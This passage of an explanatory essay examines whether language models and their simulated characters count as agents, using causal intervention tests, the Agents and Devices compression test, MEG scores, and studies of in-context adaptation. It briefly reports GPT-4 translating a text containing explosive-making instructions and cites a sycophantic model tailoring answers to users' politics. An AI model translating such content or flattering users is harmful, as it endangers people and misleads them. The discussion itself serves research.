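But the mouse on the ice also learns about the world only through its inputs. It never observes the probability of slipping, only where it ends up on each trial. The lever-pulling program in the appendix to *Discovering Agents* is a closer parallel, because a programmer wrote its code and the code stays the same throughout. When the payouts change, only the record of past payouts that the code works on differs, just as only the text differs for Edda. If the network can't have changed its policy because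 it is a fixed map from histories to moves, then neither can that program, yet the paper's algorithm finds an agent there. Kenton and colleagues even mention natural language as an easy way to tell people that an action now has different consequences.

This reply answers the objection as stated, but it leaves a practical difficulty, because a message can be false. If the game announces a reversal that never happened, Edda will push the lever down and the lamp will go out. An experimenter therefore has to change the lever itself and let the message result from that change.

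This is impossible when the network writes the whole story, including what the lever does. The lever then exists only in the text, so the sentence that reports the reversal also causes it. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that can be clearly measured and changed, and that are logically independent of one another. This advice is easy to follow for a chatbot that works with a real file system or search engine, and for Edda, because a separate program runs her lighthouse. It is hard to follow for a character in a free-running story.

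A message can also change a choice without changing its consequences. The network might make "down" more probable just because the word has appeared. The timers control for this, since their announcements can use the word "down" while making the lever useless.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) represent an adaptive agent as a "policy oracle", a rule that gives a policy for every intervention on the environment. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. They tested GPT-4 for intention by editing its prompts. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test,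 they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

Ward and colleagues then had a user ask GPT-4 to translate a French text into English. The text contained instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 translated it. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, or the name may have led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how far the terms "agent" and "policy" apply to language models. For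 their demonstrations, they counted any difference in meaning as a change of policy.

There is a mathematical reason, too, not to put much weight on the fact that the network's weights are frozen. In each layer of a typical language model, a component called attention gathers information from the context into a list of numbers, and the network then multiplies this list by a matrix of weights, W. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that deleting part of the context and changing W in the right way gives exactly the same output as keeping the context and leaving W alone. If attention produces the list a without the deleted text and a + δ with it, the required change to W is

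ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying the new matrix by a gives Wa + Wδ, which is what the old matrix gives for a + δ. For example, let W = (2, 3), a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1). The old weights give 2 + 3 = 5 with the text in place and 2 without it. The formula adds (3, 0) to W, and the new weights (5, 3) give 5 without the text. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for a layer modelled on Google's Gemma networks.

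A network given text about the lever therefore computes what a network with different weights would compute without that text. No computer actually makes this change to the weights, and each token would need a different change. The result also holds for any text and even for untrained networks, so it is not evidence of a goal. But it does show that the same change in behaviour can be described either as a new input to the old weights or as new weights, which makes the difference between them a poor basis for deciding what is an agent.

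### Inherited and proper agency

Less than a year after the verdict on frozen policies, some of the same researchers counted more things as agents. *Agency from a causal perspective*, which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues wrote in 2023 on behalf of the Causal Incentives Working Group, counts things from bacteria to governments as agents, along with reinforcement learning policies and the simulacra, or characters, of language models. It also uses Dennett's scale, on which Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. MacDermott and colleagues say language models are probably Gregorian, because people can teach them things in the prompt and they learn so much from humans in pretraining.

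Three of the post's five authors had also worked on *Discovering Agents*, and they don't explain why reinforcement learning policies are now on the list. The list comes from an informal introduction, and nobody ran the algorithms on a simulacrum to produce it. Still, the post contains a way to reconcile the two views, which is to specify how quickly a system adapts. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species grows warmer fur over many generations. A language model adapts over months through training and within seconds through its context, and these adaptations may serve different goals, such as a high score in training and a lit lamp in a conversation. In the post's own example, a sycophantic model that fits its answers to the user's politics might have the goal of pleasing the user or of getting more reward.

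Everitt's unfinished idea of a proper agent, one that doesn't merely inherit its agency from whatever made it, is directly relevant here. In his exchange with Carey under the post by Kenton and colleagues, he said he thought a human would qualify but an ant probably wouldn't quite.

He gave no formal definition, but the causal graph suggests one. A system passes if its policy still responds when the effects of its actions change but the process that created it is held fixed. A thermostat fails because the heater can affect its policy only through its designers. A game-playing program that needs retraining before it will press different buttons also fails. Edda passes because the choice still follows the lever after the reversal, although the weights have not changed.

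Edda's adaptability is inherited as well, because training gave the network its ability to use what it reads. But an inherited ability to adapt can't be disqualifying, because evolution gave humans their ability to learn. The range of changes that a system can handle seems more important. An engineer could give the thermostat a sensor that reverses its rule whenever heating makes the room colder. It would then pass the test for this change, which the engineer foresaw, but fail it for nearly every other. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's robustness by which changes in its environment it adapts to, and treat its ability to take on new goals as a separate dimension.

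Ward and colleagues discuss two programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level from left to right to collect a coin. The first was trained with the coin always at the far right, and it kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it. The second was trained with coins in many places, and it collected the coin wherever it was. Both policies were frozen, but Ward and colleagues conclude that only the second program intended to get the coin. (A modeller could still treat the coin's position as an ordinary input, like the cheese that the mouse can see.) Varied training had given the second program a flexibility that the first could have gained only through retraining.

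### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

In 2023 it was still controversial whether a network could acquire this flexibility just by predicting text. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had argued that a system that only fits observed data can learn associations but can't reason about actions and experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), replied that text is full of reports of experiments, and that the data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads it. A network might learn from such reports how to run an experiment and use the result, and then do this in a new situation.

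They began with small networks, which were not language models, and an environment of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. The networks learned by imitating an expert that intervened on each variable in turn, worked out the links, and chose the best intervention for raising a given target variable. In the training episodes, D never had any effect on E, direct or indirect. In the test episodes, the networks had to raise E, and the path through D was the strongest influence on it.

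The networks earned close to the highest possible reward. Their choices matched the best strategy more often than they matched any of four simpler ones, such as repeating the intervention that had produced the highest value so far or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked the five that mattered, the networks learned to experiment on only those five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

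This is fairly direct evidence against extending the 2022 verdict to every frozen policy. The networks' weights stayed fixed during the tests, yet they discovered through their own interventions that D affected E and acted on it. They had never seen a case in which D affected E, so they couldn't simply have stored the right response. Unlike a thermostat, they had a memory of what had happened earlier in the episode.

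Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, trained only to predict the next word. It played a game, described in words, with objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode it earned a reward for picking an object that was unique in one of these properties, without being told which property counted. In the experimental rounds Chinchilla could change a feature of an object to make it unique, pick it up and see whether this earned a reward. In the final round it could not change the objects and had to choose among several that were each unique in a different property.

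The prompt held four worked examples in which only two of the three properties mattered, and the test was on the third. Chinchilla could generalise to the third property, but only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning and it could write its own during the test. The researchers had also chosen examples with which Chinchilla did well on the two familiar properties. The experiment showed that a text predictor can adapt within the context without reinforcement learning if it gets a good deal of help. Lampinen and colleagues expected networks with practice in acting to do so more reliably.

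### Reversals that nobody announces

Later studies have removed the help. The closest to Edda's lever is Zeng and Wang's *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026). People and language models saw one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "teq", answered "left" or "right", and learned whether the answer had earned any money. At certain points, the correct answer to every word switched sides without warning. A subject who relearns one word at a time will get each word wrong once after a switch, while one who infers from a single error that the whole rule has reversed will get the next word right.

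Both people and models sometimes made this inference, but people did so much more often. Among openly available models from the Llama and Qwen families, larger ones made it in a greater share of sessions, and commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally did better than the open ones. Zeng and Wang report that in the sessions they class as showing inference, the models' accuracy jumped to about 80% right after the first error. Because they selected these sessions for high accuracy on that very trial, the share of sessions showing inference is more informative than the jump. For one set of open models, that share was 16.2%, and it rose to 76.1% after further training on other sequences of the same kind. Before that training, across all sessions, those models were right 45% of the time on the first new word after an error, slightly below chance, and 71% of the time a few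 trials later.

By the causal definition, the slow learners also adapt, because their answers come to follow the new rule and the definition doesn't require them to work it out from one error. Some language models do less than this. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) examined Centaur, a language model trained to reproduce how people behave in psychology experiments. The task was a repeated choice between two slot machines. Halfway through, the better machine became the worse one, paying out 20% of the time against 80% for the other. Centaur shifted only weakly towards the newly better machine on average, and in some of the 32 runs it didn't shift at all, although its training data had included a similar task with several reversals.

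Computer tasks are less artificial than slot machines and nonsense words. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied models that carry out such tasks by typing commands. They took tasks that a model had completed and changed something its solution relied on, while keeping the instructions and the criterion of success the same. For instance, they might make the folder where the model had written its results read-only. They kept an altered task only if the original solution now failed and some other solution worked.

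Seven models attempted the tasks. On the largest of three sets, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% when the models were not told about the change. When the instructions described the change but gave no advice on how to respond, the models recovered 71.7% of that loss on average. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out what had changed. This matters when applying the causal definition, which concerns what a system does when it has had the chance to learn of a change. A model that fails without a warning but succeeds with one has shown that it can adapt, so its first failure is weak evidence that it lacks the goal.

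Seeing that something has changed is often not enough. A judge based on GPT-5.5 read through the models' attempts and found that GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in roughly 80% of cases. GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5% of cases, and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. The weaker models more often tried the failed approach again, which resembles the mouse that keeps setting off in the same direction out of habit. (GPT-5.5 had also helped to create the altered tasks, and Singh and colleagues kept only those it could solve at least once, so comparisons with the other models need some caution.)

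They also looked at where the ability comes from. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks raised a small Qwen model's success on those tasks from 36.3% to 56.9%, but on altered tasks only from 7.1% to 11.1%. When altered tasks made up half of the training set, success on new altered tasks reached 27.6%, with almost no loss on ordinary ones. As in CoinRun, a model trained under varied conditions needs less retraining when conditions change. Training can therefore produce proper agency, in Everitt's sense, to a greater or lesser degree.

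Developers can also build the search for new mechanisms into the system. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) describes a method in which a model probes an unfamiliar environment to learn what its actions do before it starts the task. The method helped most in complex settings where what the model had learned in pretraining was wrong. With this method, Edda would try the lever a few times before nightfall.

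Some systems now update their weights during use. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares 14 ways for a model to learn from its own attempts at a series of related tasks, by keeping a record in the context, updating the weights, or both. With a small Qwen model and 109 tasks, adding a common form of reinforcement learning improved the average result for every method of keeping records. If Edda's network learned this way, a night of failed attempts with the reversed lever would change both the text in its context and its weights. The training process would then be part of the system that plays the game. The test for proper agency requires holding that process fixed, which would switch off part of what adapts.

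## Agent or device: which description explains the behaviour better

The causal definition requires experiments, which nobody can run on an old chat log. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a test that needs only a record of a system's inputs and actions. The test compares two kinds of description. A device is a system described directly by its input-output rule, such as "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating". An agent is a system described by a goal, such as "keep the room close to the setting", from which an observer works out what the system should do. If goals give the observed behaviour a higher probability than rules do, the system is probably an agent.

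An observer can describe any physical system as either an agent or a device, so Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective. It depends on which rules and goals the observer considers. The device description is better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its two descriptions are about equally simple.

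### Two mixtures and Bayes's rule

Suppose a system has received inputs x and produced outputs y. The observer lists possible devices and gives each device d a weight w_d, with the weights adding up to 1. Each device gives the outputs some probability d(y | x), and the weighted average of these is the device mixture:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x).

The mixture of goals has the same form. For each goal u, the observer works out the best action at every step. Real agents make mistakes, so the observer assumes that the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Nobody knows ε in advance, so the observer averages over all values from 0 to 1. The result is π_u(y | x), the probability of the outputs if the system is pursuing u, more or less competently. Then

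M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x).

Orseau and colleagues give "agent" and "device" an equal prior probability of one half. The halves cancel in Bayes's rule, which leaves

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

A long list of rules has no automatic advantage, because the weights add up to 1. For almost any behaviour, the list will contain a rule that fits, but that rule starts with a tiny weight.

### A triangle among balloons

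Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that an experimenter could steer around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They considered four goals, one for each balloon. A device could react only to its own last move and to the cell in front of it, which might be a wall, an empty cell or any of the four colours. That gives 24 possible situations, and there are more than 10¹⁴ rules that assign one fixed move to each situation.

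The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability under each mixture. Lower values are better, and a gap of 6.9 means odds of about 1,000 to 1.

| What the triangle did | Devices | Goals | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
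| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would have done | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Set off for one balloon, then went to another | 64.49 | 30.30 with switching, 92.14 without | agent, if it can switch |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

The detour to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's behaviour because the balloon was hard to reach, and no simple reaction to the last move and the next cell would have led to it. Someone watching the wall-follower might say that it wants to avoid walls. That was not one of the listed goals, and Orseau and colleagues think the behaviour stops looking like an agent's once the observer knows the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right".

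To account for the change of balloon, they added a switching prior, without which the device description would have explained the behaviour better. Under this prior, the agent switches to a different goal after step t with probability 1/(t + 1) and otherwise keeps its current one. An agent that never changes its goal loses little, at most ln(t + 1) on the table's scale.

The test classified the random walk as a device with probability 0.92. But a rule that gave each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have scored 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either mixture. A high probability for one description can therefore mean just that the other fits worse. MEG, a score of goal-directedness, compares a goal with random choice directly.

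A person could steer the triangle by hand, so any goal the test finds is a feature of the path, whatever steered it. The same is true of a character's moves in a transcript.

### Ten moves worked by hand

The formulas from the gridworld are simple enough to use on paper. Suppose a system has four possible actions, the observer considers four goals with equal weight, and each goal has exactly one best action at each step. If k of T moves are best for goal u, then

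π_u = (1/3)^(T−k) × 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of T. If all ten moves serve one goal, this is 1/11. That goal has a weight of one quarter, so the goal mixture gives the record at least 1/44, or about 0.023.

The device mixture treats each situation separately. If the system acted n times in some situation, and took the four actions n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, that situation contributes

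3! · n₁! · n₂! · n₃! · n₄! / (n + 3)!.

The observer multiplies these contributions. If the system met the same situation ten times and always did the same thing, the result is 3! · 10! / 13!, which is 1/286 or about 0.0035. If all ten situations were different, each contributes 3!/4! = 1/4, and the product is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Under the device description, the observer can predict a move well only if the system has met the same situation before.

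In the first case, the probability of an agent is (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286), or about 0.87. In the second, it is above 0.9999. One mistake in the ten moves would lower the goal's contribution to 1/1,320, because the observer must allow for when the mistake happened and which wrong action it was. Even with that mistake, the probability of an agent would be about 0.999 if the ten situations were different.

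### Two characters, one network

In the lighthouse game, Edda wants the lamp lit. Suppose the same network also plays Corin, a wrecker who wants the lamp out so that ships run aground. On each turn a character can push the lever up, push it down, ring the bell or wait. The four goals on the observer's list are a lit lamp, a dark lamp, a village that is awake and a rested keeper, and each has a different best move. Edda pushes the lever up on every one of ten turns, and Corin pushes it down on every one of another ten.

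Each transcript alone matches the first case of the worked example, so each character is an agent with probability 0.87. If the game presented a new situation every turn and each character still found the right move, the probability would be above 0.9999.

Now pool the twenty moves, as an observer should who wants to know about the network across all contexts. Four descriptions compete.

| Description of the twenty moves | Probability it gives them |
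|---|---|
| A goal for each character | 1/1,936, or 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| A device that reads the character's name | 1/81,796, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A device that ignores the name | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One goal for both characters | 9.0 × 10⁻¹² |

The first two figures are the squares of 1/44 and 1/286. For the device that ignores the name, all the pushes belong to one situation, with ten up and ten down, which gives 3! · 10! · 10! / 23!. A single goal does worst, because the goal of a lit lamp explains Edda's moves but makes all of Corin's mistakes, and the goal of a dark lamp does the reverse. Compared with a device that reads the name, the single-goal hypothesis has a probability below one in a million. In the same comparison, the hypothesis that each character has its own goal has a probability of 0.98.

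But the observer has to include the right hypotheses on the list. If all twenty situations were new, even a device that read the name would predict the moves no better than chance, giving them a probability of (1/4)²⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³. A single goal would make the moves ten times as probable. An observer who considered only these two hypotheses would assign a probability of 0.91 to the network having one goal, although no goal on the list fits more than half the moves.

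The order of the moves also matters if an agent can change its goal. When all of Edda's moves come first, the agent only has to switch goals once to explain the record, and the switching prior gives that sequence of goals a probability of about 1 in 2,400 (assuming the agent picks its new goal from the other three with equal probability). If Edda and Corin take turns, the agent has to switch nineteen times, and the probability drops to about 1 in 10²⁸. Giving each character its own goal explains both orders equally well. A researcher who wants to distinguish two characters from one agent that keeps changing its goal should therefore have the characters alternate moves.

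Real characters are less neatly opposed. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered a Gemma network pairs of tasks and recorded which it chose, first as the default Assistant and then under prompts that gave it other personas. For each persona they fitted utilities, numbers for how much it favours each task. The utilities of an "evil" persona correlated at −0.146 with the Assistant's. No single list of utilities could fit both well, but perfect opposites would correlate at −1, so the two are closer to unrelated than opposed. Gilg and colleagues also looked inside the network for a preference common to all personas, which one might expect if a single hidden agent were playing them all, and found no clear sign of such a preference.

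The pooled record is evidence against any one goal about the lamp, but not against a goal such as "continue each story plausibly", which Edda's and Corin's moves both serve. But to predict anything from that goal, the observer must know which continuations are plausible, and the best source for that is the network's own probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how to build such a goal for any deterministic policy. The reward is 1 for whatever action the policy would take and 0 for every other action, so a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward reproduces the policy exactly. The goal then takes as long to state as the policy and explains nothing more than the policy does.

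The test also can't be used to tell whether Edda's and Corin's goals belong to the characters or to the network. For any given move, "each character has a goal" and "the network pursues whichever goal goes with the name" predict the same probability.

### How long is the description of a network?

In the gridworld, a device was a table with 24 rows. For a language model, the obvious device is the network itself, because it maps contexts to probabilities. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the formula for using it this way. The length of a text in bits under a network is the sum of −log₂ p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the network gave each token. A hundred tokens with a probability of one quarter each would take 200 bits.

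That figure assumes that the observer already has the network. Describing the network takes far more bits. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so a network with 8 billion weights takes up 128 billion bits. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) notes that eight of each weight's 16 bits record its rough size and typically carry only two or three bits of information. Removing the redundancy would leave about 10 or 11 bits per weight, or more than 80 billion bits in total.

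Another way to describe a network is to give the recipe for training it. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) explains prequential coding, in which a sender and a receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first training example using the network's current predictions, both train on it, and they repeat this with the next example. At the end the receiver has all the data and the trained network, without having been sent any weights. On a set of handwritten digits, this method coded the labels in 4.10 kilobits, about 2% of their original length.

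To find the network's share of the message, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) subtracts the length of the data when encoded with the finished network from the total. If training used 10 trillion tokens and the prediction loss averaged 0.01 bits per token above its final value (invented numbers), the network would account for 100 billion bits. The paper calls this estimate crude and non-rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) later proved that this kind of excess is an upper bound on the length of the trained weights, provided that length is measured relative to the weights the training procedure tends to produce.

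"Edda wants the lamp lit" takes fewer than 200 bits as plain text, compared with 80 billion for the network, but it predicts only that Edda will push the lever up, not the words the network will use to write this. To give the actual tokens a probability, the observer also needs a language model that turns "Edda pushes the lever up" into prose. Both descriptions then include the bits needed to specify a network, and these roughly cancel.

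For raw text, the result depends on whether the observer counts the network's complexity against the device description. If it isn't counted, no goal can predict the text better than the network in the long run, because the program drew the tokens from the network's own probabilities. If all of it is counted, a single conversation is far too short for the network's better predictions to make up for the penalty. A researcher can avoid the problem by reducing the text to a few moves, as in the lighthouse example, and comparing goals with short rules about those moves, but the result then applies only to the moves and not to the writing.

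### Why a universal prior blurs the line

Orseau and colleagues also considered counting every program that a computer could run as a possible device. In this scheme, which goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, a program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. One such program combines a general planner with the goal of a lit lamp. It is a device by the definition, but it makes the same predictions as the agent Edda, and its only disadvantage is the length of the planner. If the planner takes c bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed about 2^c to 1, however long the transcript. The value of c depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in planner, c would be close to zero, and the test could hardly distinguish an agent from a device.

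Any deterministic device can also be described as a perfect agent of some kind. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved that for every deterministic policy there is some combination of goal and believed environment for which that policy alone is optimal. They used an environment in which any departure from the policy makes success impossible. They describe the result as a challenge that the test in *Agents and Devices* would have to overcome. They add that attributing such goals and beliefs will rarely if ever be fruitful, and suspect that a good theory of limited reasoners would explain why. The gridworld test avoided the problem because its list of possible goals contained only the four balloons.

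Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior as one remedy, which penalises programs for running time as well as length. A planner is slow, so describing an agent as a device that contains a planner now incurs a large penalty. The goal description still isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, however, so everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest, as an example, giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−2ℓ), but they don't derive this weight.

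The same difficulty arises in practice. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short Python programs to explain an actor's past actions, and weighted the programs by Bayes's rule. In a simulated household where language models did the chores, the programs predicted the next action better than a method that infers beliefs and goals. They also outperformed that method at predicting the actions of people who moved around a grid and carried blocks, though human observers predicted better than the programs on some goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

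This is weaker evidence than it first appears that scripts describe language-model characters better than goals do, because a Python program can contain a goal and a planner. Jha and colleagues wrote ten programs themselves to generate behaviour, and some of these searched for the best route to their targets, for instance to find every green block. The definition classes such a program as a device, although it is an agent by any ordinary standard.

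### The network that wants to win at Go

One example in *Agents and Devices*, AlphaGo, is much closer to a language model than a triangle is. AlphaGo, which beat the European Go champion in 2015, combined a search through possible continuations with a policy network, which takes a board position and returns a probability for each legal move. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy network to predict experts' moves, using 30 million positions. It predicted 57% of the moves correctly. They then trained a copy by reinforcement learning in games against earlier versions of itself, rewarding only the final result. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 continuations before each move.

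Described as a device, the policy network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights. The description "It wants to win at the game of Go" is much shorter. Orseau and colleagues conclude that there may be strong reason to describe a system by its goals "even if it is entirely reactive", though they didn't calculate a probability for the Go network.

The causal definition doesn't count this frozen network as an agent, because the network would go on taking territory even if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won. Orseau and colleagues' test does count it as one, because they consider only how it plays under one set of rules, where it plays like someone who wants to win. The two tests would also give different results for a language model that pursued one goal competently in every context but didn't adjust when its actions stopped working.

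The short description, "it wants to win", leaves out a way of finding good moves, and an observer can't predict a single move without one. In the gridworld, a computer could work out the best route to every balloon. Nobody can work out the best moves in Go like this, so the observer would have to use another strong Go program instead, with weights of its own.

The goal also predicts behaviour badly where the network has systematic weaknesses. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied superhuman Go programs that lose to simple strategies, many involving cyclic patterns of stones. They tried three defences, and newly trained opponents beat all three. The formula for π_u treats mistakes as random and spread evenly over the wrong moves. Someone who knew the weakness could also predict the mistakes by adding a small rule to the goal.

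*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which plays at grandmaster level without search. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately with the queen. A player who wanted to win would do so every time, but the network assigned that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%.

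"Entirely reactive" needs qualification too. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela's policy network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead within the single pass that produces a move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 puzzles in which the network reached the right answer in its middle layers but output a different move. The later layers favoured safer play, and when the researchers counteracted this preference, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In 97% of them, the same system's separate estimate of the chance of winning had been higher for the right move than for the network's final move.

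None of this would change the result of the test in *Agents and Devices*, which depends only on inputs and outputs. A network that looks ahead and one that has stored good reactions count equally as agents if they make the same moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network only to imitate the position values that a conventional chess engine calculated. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is also grandmaster level. "It wants to win" describes its play about as well as it describes Leela's, although nobody rewarded this network for winning.

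### Few actions and lucky fits

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the way *Agents and Devices* defines agents by compression. The first is that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, its rule is already so short that describing the system by a goal can't be shorter.

Suppose Edda can only push the lever up or down, the situation never changes, and the observer considers two goals, a lit lamp and a dark one. If Edda pushes up k times out of T, the device mixture and the mixture of goals both give the record a probability of k! (T − k)! / (T + 1)!, so the probability of an agent stays at one half for every possible record, however long. The causal definition avoids this problem because a researcher can reverse what the lever does and see whether Edda starts pushing the other way.

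This objection doesn't apply to text in general, because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and long contexts hardly ever repeat. But researchers often reduce text to two options, such as whether a chatbot complies or refuses, and then the objection applies unless the situations vary. If Edda meets ten different situations and makes the right push in each, the device mixture assigns those pushes a probability of 1/1,024 and the goal mixture assigns them 1/11, so the probability that Edda is an agent is 0.99.

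Kenton and colleagues' second objection is that compression considers only what a system actually does, so it may count something as an agent because its behaviour happens to be optimal, like the rock that fits the pipe. The worked example has the same problem. A system that repeats one action ten times in an unchanging situation gets a 0.87 probability of being an agent if that action is best for any of the four goals, and 0.998 after a hundred repetitions. These figures are high partly because the device mixture averages over every possible set of probabilities for the four actions, and few of those sets come close to "always do the same". An observer who gave the four rules of this kind, one for each action, the same weights and error rates as the four goals would get 0.5, which is better but still makes the system as likely to be an agent as a device.

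When the test is applied to text, copying is much more likely than luck to produce a false positive. There is only about a 1 in 260,000 chance that ten random choices among four moves will all serve the same goal out of a possible four. But in a printed detective story, every step the inspector takes may serve to catch the culprit, and the test would classify her as an agent with near certainty. It would give the same result for a network that recited the story from memory. The steps fit the goal because a writer chose them with that goal in mind, but nothing in the book or the recitation is pursuing the culprit now.

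The test can detect a recitation if the observer adds records from a world where the same actions have different effects. Suppose a recording of Edda pushes the lever up ten times in the ordinary game and ten times after the engineer has reversed the lever and the game has announced it. The goal of lighting the lamp now explains only half of the twenty moves, and the mixture of goals gives them a probability of 9.0 × 10⁻¹², as it did for Edda and Corin together. The device mixture gives them 1/1,771 because all twenty are the same action. The odds that the recording is a device are therefore more than 10 million to 1. Pooling records in this way adds the causal definition's experiment to the compression test. If someone added games played under reversed rules, the goal of winning would also explain the behaviour of AlphaGo's policy network much less well.

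## Measures of goal-directedness and the choice of target

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues define in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compares a goal with random choice instead of with a device. To calculate it, an observer needs to know how often the system takes each action in each situation, and needs a utility function, which gives a value to every outcome.

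1. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These model policies range from the worst possible to the best possible, and each assumes nothing about the system beyond its level of success.
2. Among them, find the one that best predicts the system's actual choices. Its accuracy is the average of ln m, where m is the probability it gave to the action the system took. Perfect prediction has an accuracy of 0, and anything worse is negative.
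3. Subtract the accuracy of guessing at random, which is −ln n if there are n possible actions. If the system makes several decisions, add up the differences.

For a single decision, a model policy gives action d in situation s a probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | d, s]), where E[U | d, s] is the average utility of the action in that situation and β represents competence. At β = 0 the policy is random, at a very high β it almost always takes the best action, and at a negative β it favours bad ones. When β is positive, mistakes that lose more utility are less likely, whereas Orseau and colleagues treat all wrong moves as equally likely.

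In the paper's example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and walks towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best model policy also succeeds 80% of the time, which requires β = ln 2. That policy's accuracy is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing has an accuracy of ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

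For any success rate p, the score in this example is ln 2 − H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the mouse's success.

### Three properties and a windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score has three properties. The first is that it stays the same if every utility is multiplied by a nonzero number or increased by a constant. An older technique, which puts the utilities into the formula with β fixed at 1, lacks this property. Its accuracy for the perfect mouse is −0.13, and doubling the utilities changes this to −0.018, although the mouse's preferences are the same. Because the multiplier can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues find this reasonable, since the score reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, but they note that one could give such a mouse a negative score.

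The second property is that the score ranges from zero, for a random policy, to the sum of ln n over all decisions, for a policy that is the only optimal one. Ten decisions like the mouse's could therefore add up to 6.9. A bigger task gives a system more chances to show that it has a goal, so raw scores from tasks of different sizes aren't comparable.

The third is that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect.

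They also computed scores in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. A program has to walk from the top left corner to the top right without stepping on the cliff squares between them, while a wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 for the utility function that the environment used. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four, the best policies scored 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. Their explanation is that more policies do well when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. (They don't explain the small rise at four squares.)

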